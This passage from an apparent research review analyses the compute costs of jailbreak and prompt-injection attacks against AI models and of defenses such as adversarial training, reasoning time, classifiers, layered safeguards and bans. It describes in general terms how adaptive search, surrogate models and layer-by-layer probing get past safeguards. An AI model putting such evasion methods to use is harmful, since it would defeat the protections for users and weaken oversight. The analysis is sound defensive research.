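An agent's task completion rate helps show whether a defense has made it less useful, as the refusal rate does for a chat model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that an earlier project had jointly trained for chat safety. Adaptive injections succeeded against it only 2.4% of the time, but it completed only 7.6% of tasks without an attack, and an agent that does so little is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

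### Automated attackers for commercial products

OpenAI has published the most about using this kind of training on deployed products. For its Atlas browser agent, the automated attacker tries each injection in a simulator and reads the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI hopes that this access, together with its compute, will let it find attacks before outsiders do. When it retrains the agent, it prioritizes attacks that currently work. The company doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, but aims to keep making it harder to carry out.

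In a controlled experiment with GPT-Red's training method, OpenAI trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks first, and one that kept learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. The finished GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the public contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants.

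GPT-5.6's measured robustness depends heavily on the test. According to OpenAI, the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6.

In harder tests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on task types left out of its robustness training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, although scoring errors make 100% unreachable on some tests. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's normal capabilities, and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

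GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a contest, but the writers weren't targeting GPT-5.6 and couldn't adapt their attacks to it.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses

An adaptive attack is tailored to the specific defense it targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) used such attacks to test 12 published defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

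Their automated attacks all work in a loop. Each attack proposes some inputs, scores how well they work against the defended model, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One version follows gradients, one trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and one has a language model mutate successful prompts. For each defense, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

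| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on existing attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters outside the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

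MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of prompt injections, but the adaptive search reached 96% in the same setting. MELON compares the model's actions with those in a second run that uses a hidden dummy instruction. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defense works, and 95% of the time with them.

The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset of cases, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. Nine months later, GPT-Red beat human contestants by a wide margin. The tests were too different to compare directly, but developers can no longer assume that people will find the attacks that automated search misses.

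Nasr and colleagues think adversarial training can give real robustness, but only when the trainer searches for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. Latent training and joint training both include such a search. Neither was among the 12 defenses tested, so the results don't show whether they would hold up.

### What happens to curves measured with fixed attacks

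If a developer plots the success rate of a fixed list of attacks against training compute, the curve will probably fall steeply, because the model is learning to recognize those attacks. The curve doesn't show how much compute an attacker would need to write a new one.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on fixed attacks with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, the success rate of fixed attacks fell by more than half, from 13.1% to 6.2%, but the success rate of adaptive attacks fell only from 41.3% to 39.8%. Testing on fixed attacks alone would have greatly overstated how much the training helped.

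The slope that Howe and colleagues measured is more reliable than this, because their attack searched for a new string for every text. But they didn't redesign the attack around the training, and simply moving the string to the start of the text defeated the defense. Their slope is therefore best treated as the best case for a defender using that kind of training.

In earlier research on image classifiers, simple variants of known attacks also repeatedly broke published defenses, until researchers settled on strong automated attacks as a common test. That made it possible to study how robustness scales. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) forecasts that adversarial training on a standard set of small images would level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, compared with 74% for the paper's best model. It estimates that human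 accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows the original object.

This forecast doesn't apply to language models. The image attacks could change each pixel only slightly, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Researchers also haven't yet agreed on an attack on language models that is strong enough to serve as the common test.

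### Whether unlimited budgets exaggerate the danger

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample compute and deliberately didn't measure how hard each defense was to break. A developer could fairly object that real attackers have limited budgets. If a defense turns an attack that needs almost no compute into one that takes a day on a cluster of GPUs, it will stop many people, even if the attack succeeds 96% of the time in the paper.

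Suppose that breaking a shopping agent takes 64 rented GPUs for a day at $2 an hour each, or about $3,100. A fraudster who makes $50 from each hijacked purchase has to reuse the attack 62 times to break even. The fraudster loses money if the developer notices and retrains the agent after ten purchases, but if the attack works for a month on thousands of users, the $3,100 is small compared with what the fraudster makes.

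Nasr and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't think a day of GPU time is nearly enough to qualify. Some of the breaks also took little computing power, since human contestants wrote 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching by hand.

However, some of the automated attacks had advantages that outside attackers might lack. In the tests of filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. OpenAI also warns that its contest-style tests of GPT-Red overstate the success of real attackers, because the tests leave out the safeguards around the model.

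The objection is a good reason to measure success at several budgets, but it doesn't make the original near-zero rates credible, because they came from tests with very little attack effort. Zhang and colleagues made a start on measuring this by giving four of their trained attackers two attempts each on every task. The share of tasks with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after eight. Eight independent attempts with a 0.25% chance each would reach only 2.0%, or less if some tasks were harder than others. Some of the later attackers must therefore have been better than the first at finding the defender's remaining weaknesses, so a test with one attacker would have overstated the defense's strength, however many attempts it allowed.

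## Defense while the model is running

Adversarial training happens before anyone uses the model, so the developer has to guess which attacks to include. A developer can also use compute on each request, by letting the model reason for longer or having another model check the exchange. The developer can add or adjust this defense without retraining the model.

The drawback is that longer reasoning, like the always-on classifier in the earlier example, adds compute to every reply instead of requiring a fixed amount. If it adds 10^13 FLOP per reply, a service with a billion requests a day uses as much extra compute in under two and a half hours as that example's whole adversarial training run.

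Most of this compute is used on requests from honest users. If c is the added compute per request and f is the share of requests that are attacks, the developer uses c/f per attack. If c is 10^13 FLOP and one request in 10,000 is an attack, that is 10^17 FLOP per attack.

On the other hand, the defense scales automatically with the number of attacks because the model checks each attempt. If the developer charges for reasoning by the token, attackers pay for the reasoning that resists them. Longer reasoning also usually improves ordinary answers, so a developer might want some of it anyway.

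### Reasoning time

*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, published by OpenAI in January 2025, is the main study of this idea. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. Most of the graphs plot the attacker's effort against reasoning compute, which is on a logarithmic scale, and use color to show how often the attack succeeded. Depending on the attack, effort means the length of the prompt or the number of tries, optimization steps or instructions planted in a web page.

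The clearest results came from arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem and ignore anything between two markers, where the attacker had planted text to make it give a particular wrong answer. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but at any fixed level of effort, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose before it fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The success rate of prompt injections in web pages also fell to zero in most settings.

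Reasoning helped much less against an attacker model that could reword a harmful request up to 25 times. The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules. Once the attacker removes any sign of bad intent, the policy may allow the question, even though the grader counts the answer as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a developer much, because real misuse often involves questions that also have innocent uses.

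White-box attacks were also harder to stop. When the attacker could replace the embeddings with any numbers, the success rate quickly approached 100%. When the size of those numbers was limited, longer reasoning helped, but an attacker who controlled enough of them still often succeeded.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks found at other levels succeeded 19% to 21% of the time against the top three levels, compared with 36% against the lowest.

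These results don't give an attack-defense slope in the earlier sense, because the graphs measure attacker effort in tokens, tries or steps instead of FLOP. The defender's returns from more reasoning also seem to diminish. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on harmful requests split into parts that the model had to put together. In the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium effort, but only to 92% at high effort.

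Longer reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that makes the model reason less. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if the attacker can't see it. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more places where harmful material can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

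### When reasoning survives a stronger attack

Attacks through images were a particular problem for OpenAI. On a set of altered pictures, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as reasoning increased. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tried to explain why. According to its "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" (RICH), compute at run time helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If an altered image stops a model from following instructions, reasoning about its safety rules won't help.

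The researchers tested three versions of a small vision model, with no, light or heavy adversarial training. A white-box attacker changed an image step by step until the model misdescribed an object's shape, color or texture. The defense was an instruction to trust a written description over the image. The researchers repeated this instruction up to five times as a crude way to add compute. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

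| Adversarial training | No instruction | Given once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The defense made the heavily trained model about 2.5 times as hard to attack, but the untrained model only about 1.2 times as hard. A single copy of the instruction produced most of that gain, and going from one copy to five added only about a quarter more steps.

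McDonald and colleagues then limited the attacker to smaller changes, which kept the images closer to the training data. The instruction now added 8.4 steps to the attack on the lightly trained model, up from 2.5, and they count this as support for the hypothesis. But the model was also harder to attack without the instruction, so the proportional gain rose only from 37% to 45%. The proportional gain matters more for an attacker who has to spend compute on every step, so this evidence looks weaker to me than the comparison between models.

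A test with ready-made altered images supports the main claim. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the model with heavy adversarial training from 62.0% to 73.0%. Models without adversarial training gained less, and their gains were not statistically significant. One of them had 90 billion parameters and went from 27.0% to 27.5%, so size didn't replace adversarial training in this test. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Without step-by-step reasoning, the heavily trained model scored 62.0% on those images, compared with 69.5% for the model without adversarial training.

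*Get RICH or Die Scaling* advises developers to use both training and reasoning because, under its hypothesis, the benefit of reasoning depends on earlier training. The experiments used images and mostly small models, so applying the result to text jailbreaks is an extrapolation.

### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier doesn't depend on the attacked model's judgment. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. A probe reads the model's internal signals, usually by taking a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed.

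The best-documented examples are Anthropic's. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples of each, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. They tested the classifiers on a sample of prompts from human attackers. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both cut it to 0.5%.

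In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak for this prototype. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

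Anthropic then let the public attack the improved system, according to its project web page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end of the week, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking it, and four of them had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a clearly universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its reply so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it. Such tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

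The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the original pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent on only suspicious exchanges. If c₁ is the compute for the first check, c₂ the compute for the second, and e the share of exchanges sent on, the average compute per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

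The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Counting the second classifier's compute as 1, the average per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final system replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of exchanges. The average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the model's compute.

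This largely solves the problem of paying for honest use, since nearly all the checking compute now goes to exchanges that look suspicious.

| System | Compute, relative to the original | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
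| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust because its testers found the fewest vulnerabilities per query. The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the original system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. That chance rises to almost half at the rate for two classifiers in sequence. The tests also used different questions, and the systems guarded different models.

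Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table for the original design. At 0.05%, a service with a billion requests a day would still refuse 500,000 of them, presumably most from honest users.

These systems can still be broken. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that fully automated black-box search has since produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

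### Whether layers multiply

Developers often stack several defenses, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. In the ideal case, the layers fail independently. If each lets through one attack in ten, two layers let through one in 100 and four let through one in 10,000. Going from two layers to four therefore doubles the compute used on layers and multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs by 100, a far better return on compute than in any of the adversarial training experiments.

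That depends on the layers failing on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers. If the layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ and p₂ both at 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

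| Correlation between failures | Share past both layers | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1 (identical failures) | 10% | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the extra layer less than doubles the attacker's work, instead of multiplying it by ten.

Real layers can fall near either end of this range. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions proposed by AI agents, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If the judges had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A list of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own and 1.3% when paired with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent layers.

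A layer that performs better on its own may add nothing to a stack of defenses. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules missed 20% fewer actions, but any group of three judges would already have caught all the additional actions they flagged. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier for similar reasons. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than another external classifier's scores were, and the combination stopped more attacks.

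Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the defenses, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's did. They tested seven safeguards around a weakly protected open model. One filter, which looks for improbable text, blocked every request ending in a string of optimized characters but none of 100 fluently worded attacks. Only a separate guard model helped much against the fluent attacks, cutting their success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the time.

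They also found that much of the correlation between layers came from the requests themselves. Some harmful requests are easy to get past any defense, so two safeguards tend to fail on the same ones even if they work in unrelated ways. The layers' wrongful refusals of harmless requests also add up. Measurements of single layers suggested that the whole stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

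An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose that each layer takes ten tries to beat and that the solutions can be combined. Two layers then take 20 tries and four take 40, instead of the 100 and 10,000 needed if the attacker had to beat them all at once. Doubling the number of layers only doubles the attacker's work, a slope of 1. Developers can make this harder by returning the same refusal from every layer, though differences in timing may still reveal which layer it was.

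### Bans, rate limits and repairs

A company that runs its own model can also respond to an attacker's behavior over time. Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 tries and each try costs $0.01, so a success costs $100 on average. If the company bans an account after 20 blocked tries and a new account costs $5, each try costs another $0.25, and the average cost of a success rises to $2,600. The ban raises the attacker's cost as much as making each try 26 times less likely to work would, and it uses almost no compute.

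Rules for banning users have to allow for false alarms. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day will trigger three or four refusals a year. A company that counted refusals over an account's whole life would eventually ban loyal customers, so it should look for many refusals in a short time.

Rate limits slow an attack, but the attacker can make up for this by paying for more accounts. If each account is limited to 100 tries a day, 10,000 tries take 100 days with one account or one day with 100 accounts.

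Tests of classifiers often leave out measures such as account bans. UK AISI ran its automated search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it notes that the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts for so many blocked requests. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving checks on single exchanges may not be enough. However, someone who already has a working jailbreak needs few tries and may never attract attention.

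Once a company discovers a jailbreak, it can retrain its classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that does this at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. After staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

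Faster repair makes an attack less profitable. If a jailbreak cost $3,000 to find and earns $100 an hour, a repair after 65 hours leaves the attacker with a profit of $3,500, and a repair after 20 hours leaves a loss of $1,000. But those hours are counted from when the company confirms the threat. If it takes five days to notice the attack, the attacker earns $18,500 before costs with the slow repair and $14,000 with the fast one. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more from better detection than from faster retraining. Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it starts, so an attack used only a few times could escape it.

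Repairs also do little against someone who needs an answer only once. A fraudster needs a jailbreak that keeps working, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon can still use them after the company fixes the flaw.

These measures work only if the company controls the computer that runs the model. Anyone who downloads openly released weights can run the model without classifiers, account bans or limits on attempts. The developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. This is probably part of why *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

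A company that hosts an open model can put classifiers around its own copy, but attackers can use another copy. The developer therefore has to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It also finds that adding a second protection inside the model makes it more resistant to some attacks.

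## Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Openly released weights also help people attack models they can't download. An attacker can search for a jailbreak on an open model, called the surrogate, and send only the finished attack to the guarded model. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Failed attempts on the surrogate can't get the attacker banned, and the attacker can use white-box methods that can't be run on a closed model.

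The attacker can also spread the cost of one search over many targets. If the search costs S, each delivery costs c, and the attack works on a share t of M targets, the average cost per broken target is

(S + M × c) / (M × t)

If S is $300, c is $1 and t is 15%, each break costs about $2,007 on average with one target, $507 with four and $107 with twenty. For very large M, only the delivery cost matters, and the average cost per break approaches c/t, or about $6.70.

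An attacker's use of a surrogate also changes how much a developer gains from compute spent on defense. Adversarial training lengthens a search on the guarded model but has no effect on a search on the surrogate. Against a surrogate attack, it can help only by lowering t, so the attack-defense slope depends on how fast t falls as the developer trains more. None of the studies below measured that rate.

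### From the first transfer attacks to newer models

Zou and colleagues (2023), who introduced the white-box gradient attack described earlier, made the idea well known. They prepared strings of text on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial chatbots. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the strings worked over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a success rate of around 24% across four commercial models for an attack prepared on Vicuna alone. All of these results are for chatbots that are now several generations old.

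Gradient attacks transfer much less well to newer models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reused attacks that had worked on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gradient attack succeeded on 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rewriting attack reached 18.7% and 27.3%, and the paper's own reinforcement learning method reached 64.0% and 71.3%. All three attacks used the same Qwen3 model as the surrogate, so most of the difference came from the kind of attack.

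How well an attack transfers also depends on the surrogate model. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks prepared on a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests several reasons for the low rate, including filters around the model, its size and its safety training, but doesn't separate their effects. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found only limited transfer of image attacks to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and identified the surrogate's size as a key factor. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) likewise recommends larger open surrogates, because attacks that beat weaker models often failed on the largest open model it tested. Improving transfer with a larger surrogate takes more compute at every step of the search.

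### A ceiling on transfer

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how transfer changes as the attacker uses more compute. They ran the gradient attack on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and tested the results on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. Within ten steps, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model but only 15% of requests to the large one. The success rate on the large model rose over the first few steps and then leveled off.

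Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target determine this ceiling, and that extra compute doesn't raise it. That makes sense, because the search only gets feedback from the surrogate. Once the small surrogate complies, its internal numbers give little guidance on why the large target still refuses.

The evidence for a fixed ceiling is thin, though. The search ran for only ten steps, while Howe and colleagues ran the same attack for 128. The paper is also inconsistent about the surrogate, which is listed as the small Qwen model in the results but as a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters in the description of the setup. If it was the Tulu model, the attacker would save no compute per step by searching on the surrogate instead of the target.

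If such a ceiling exists, it changes how attacks scale. Suppose that an attack must first break the surrogate and then has a fixed chance T of working on the target. The success rate is then

P = T × F(A)

where F(A) is the success rate on the surrogate with attack compute A. If the odds of breaking the surrogate rise in proportion to A, the compute needed for a success rate P is proportional to P/(T − P). With T at 15%, raising P from 2% to 10% takes 13 times as much compute, and raising it from 10% to 14% takes another seven times as much. No amount of compute reaches 20%.

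When the attacker's target success rate is close to the ceiling T, a small improvement in defense greatly increases the compute the attacker needs. Lowering T from 15% to 12% multiplies the compute needed for 10% success by 2.5, and lowering it below 10% makes that rate impossible. But the attacker can raise T by changing the surrogate or the kind of attack, as the gap between 2% and 64% on o4-mini shows. A developer can therefore infer little about other attacks from a low ceiling measured for one.

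### Why attacks transfer

Attacks may carry over because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak techniques and collected ten replies to each combination from every model. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's internal representation. The more of these neighbors two models shared, the higher their similarity score.

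Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, especially a similar one. Transfer was also high between some dissimilar models, but it was not low between any highly similar ones.

Angell and colleagues then made surrogates more similar to their targets by training them to copy the targets' replies to 52,000 harmless prompts. In one surrogate-target pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks transferred better after this training in all three pairs tested. The targets were open models, but the method would be worrying for a commercial service, because the attacker asks it only ordinary questions until the attack is ready. They therefore recommend safeguards outside the model. A surrogate trained on harmless replies learns nothing about a separate classifier that those prompts never trigger.

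In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind transfer in four open models. They measured each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Moving the state in this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. The gradient attack produced 10,000 strings per model, and those that transferred best pushed the state strongly in the opposite direction. Requests that activated the refusal direction weakly were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly.

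Not every attack transfers. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on text can, while attacks on a model's internal numbers usually can't. Suppose that a network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of internal numbers for the input x and w is a list of weights. Another network can compute exactly the same function with its internal numbers rotated. Changing the text then affects both networks equally. But adding δ to the internal numbers shifts one output by w · δ and the other by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For the best attack on a network with H internal numbers and a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the other network is about

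√(2 / (πH))

of the original effect. With H at 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

Their experiments supported this. Optimized embeddings that broke one language model mostly had no effect on others, while text strings prepared on two models that read both images and text succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time on 14 other models. This gives the developer an advantage. It can train against embedding attacks with little compute, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, but an outsider can't use such attacks on a closed model and has to search through text.

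Chance also affects which jailbreaks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training, tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated how often each prompt worked on different models.

| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
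|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed a model's weaknesses almost as much as using different data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27% of model pairs. Even so, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. These models had at most 1 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

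Products built on the same open model could therefore share nearly all its weaknesses. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples in later training, and a company that uses its own training data might change more.

### Transfer between AI agents in public competitions

The largest body of evidence on transfer comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. In the first, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks on the more robust models transferred well to weaker ones, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

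A second competition focused on prompt injections that the agent also had to hide from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants. The researchers reran 2,679 of these attacks on every model in the competition.

| Source of the attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
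| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on the rest |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The Opus row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model to another, so some of those attacks may have been developed first on weaker models, which would make transfer look higher than it is. But attacks didn't always work a second time even on the model they came from, so some of the failures to transfer were due to chance.

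This pattern is inconvenient for an attacker who develops attacks on one model to use on another. Attacks found on robust models tend to work on the most other models, but they are harder to find. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about once in 200 attempts, compared with once in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus is also closed, so an attacker searching on it under normal conditions would risk a ban. Qwen is open, which removes that risk, but none of the attacks found on it worked on Opus. Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between two small open models.

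One attack idea can still work across many scenarios and models. A single participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Trying several models

Someone who wants an answer to a harmful request may not care which model gives it. Suppose that an attack has a 15% chance of transferring to each of four models. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one falls is

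1 − 0.85^4 = 48%

If the models share weaknesses, their outcomes are correlated. We can represent this simply by assuming that all four have the same outcome with probability r and independent outcomes otherwise. The correlation between any two models' outcomes is then r.

| Correlation | At least one model falls | All four fall | Average number that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.05% | 0.6 |
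| 0.5 | 31% | 7.5% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 0.6 |

When models' weaknesses are correlated, it is harder to find one model that will comply, but all four are far more likely to fail at once. Someone who needs an answer from only one model does best when the models have different weaknesses. A criminal who plants a prompt injection on a popular web page may prefer shared weaknesses, since a single attack could then hijack nearly every agent that reads the page.

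The average number of broken models doesn't depend on correlation. It is 0.6 here, so preparing an attack on a surrogate saves money only if the search costs less than 60% as much as breaking a guarded model directly. In the small-Qwen experiment, a search step took about a sixteenth as much compute on the surrogate as on the target, which would be well below that limit.

Real models seem to fail fairly independently. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, ran the gradient attack separately on four open language models from different families. It succeeded on 24.0% to 46.2% of requests on each model, and 75.0% of requests succeeded on at least one. They also tested an image-based attack on LLaVA models, which read both images and text. The table compares their results with those calculated for complete overlap, where every request that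 succeeds on any model also succeeds on the most vulnerable one, and for independence, where success on one model doesn't change the chance of success on another.

| Models tried | Complete overlap | Measured | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models from different families | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Four LLaVA models | 75.2% | 87.6% | 95.1% |
| Two models of the same LLaVA version | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.3% |

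The more closely related the models were, the closer the result came to complete overlap. Xiang and colleagues tuned a new attack for each model, so these figures measure how often models fail on the same request. A single attack transferred between models would probably succeed less often. Adding a defense to all four language models cut the combined success rate from 75.0% to 46.1%, and a different defense cut it to 37.3%.

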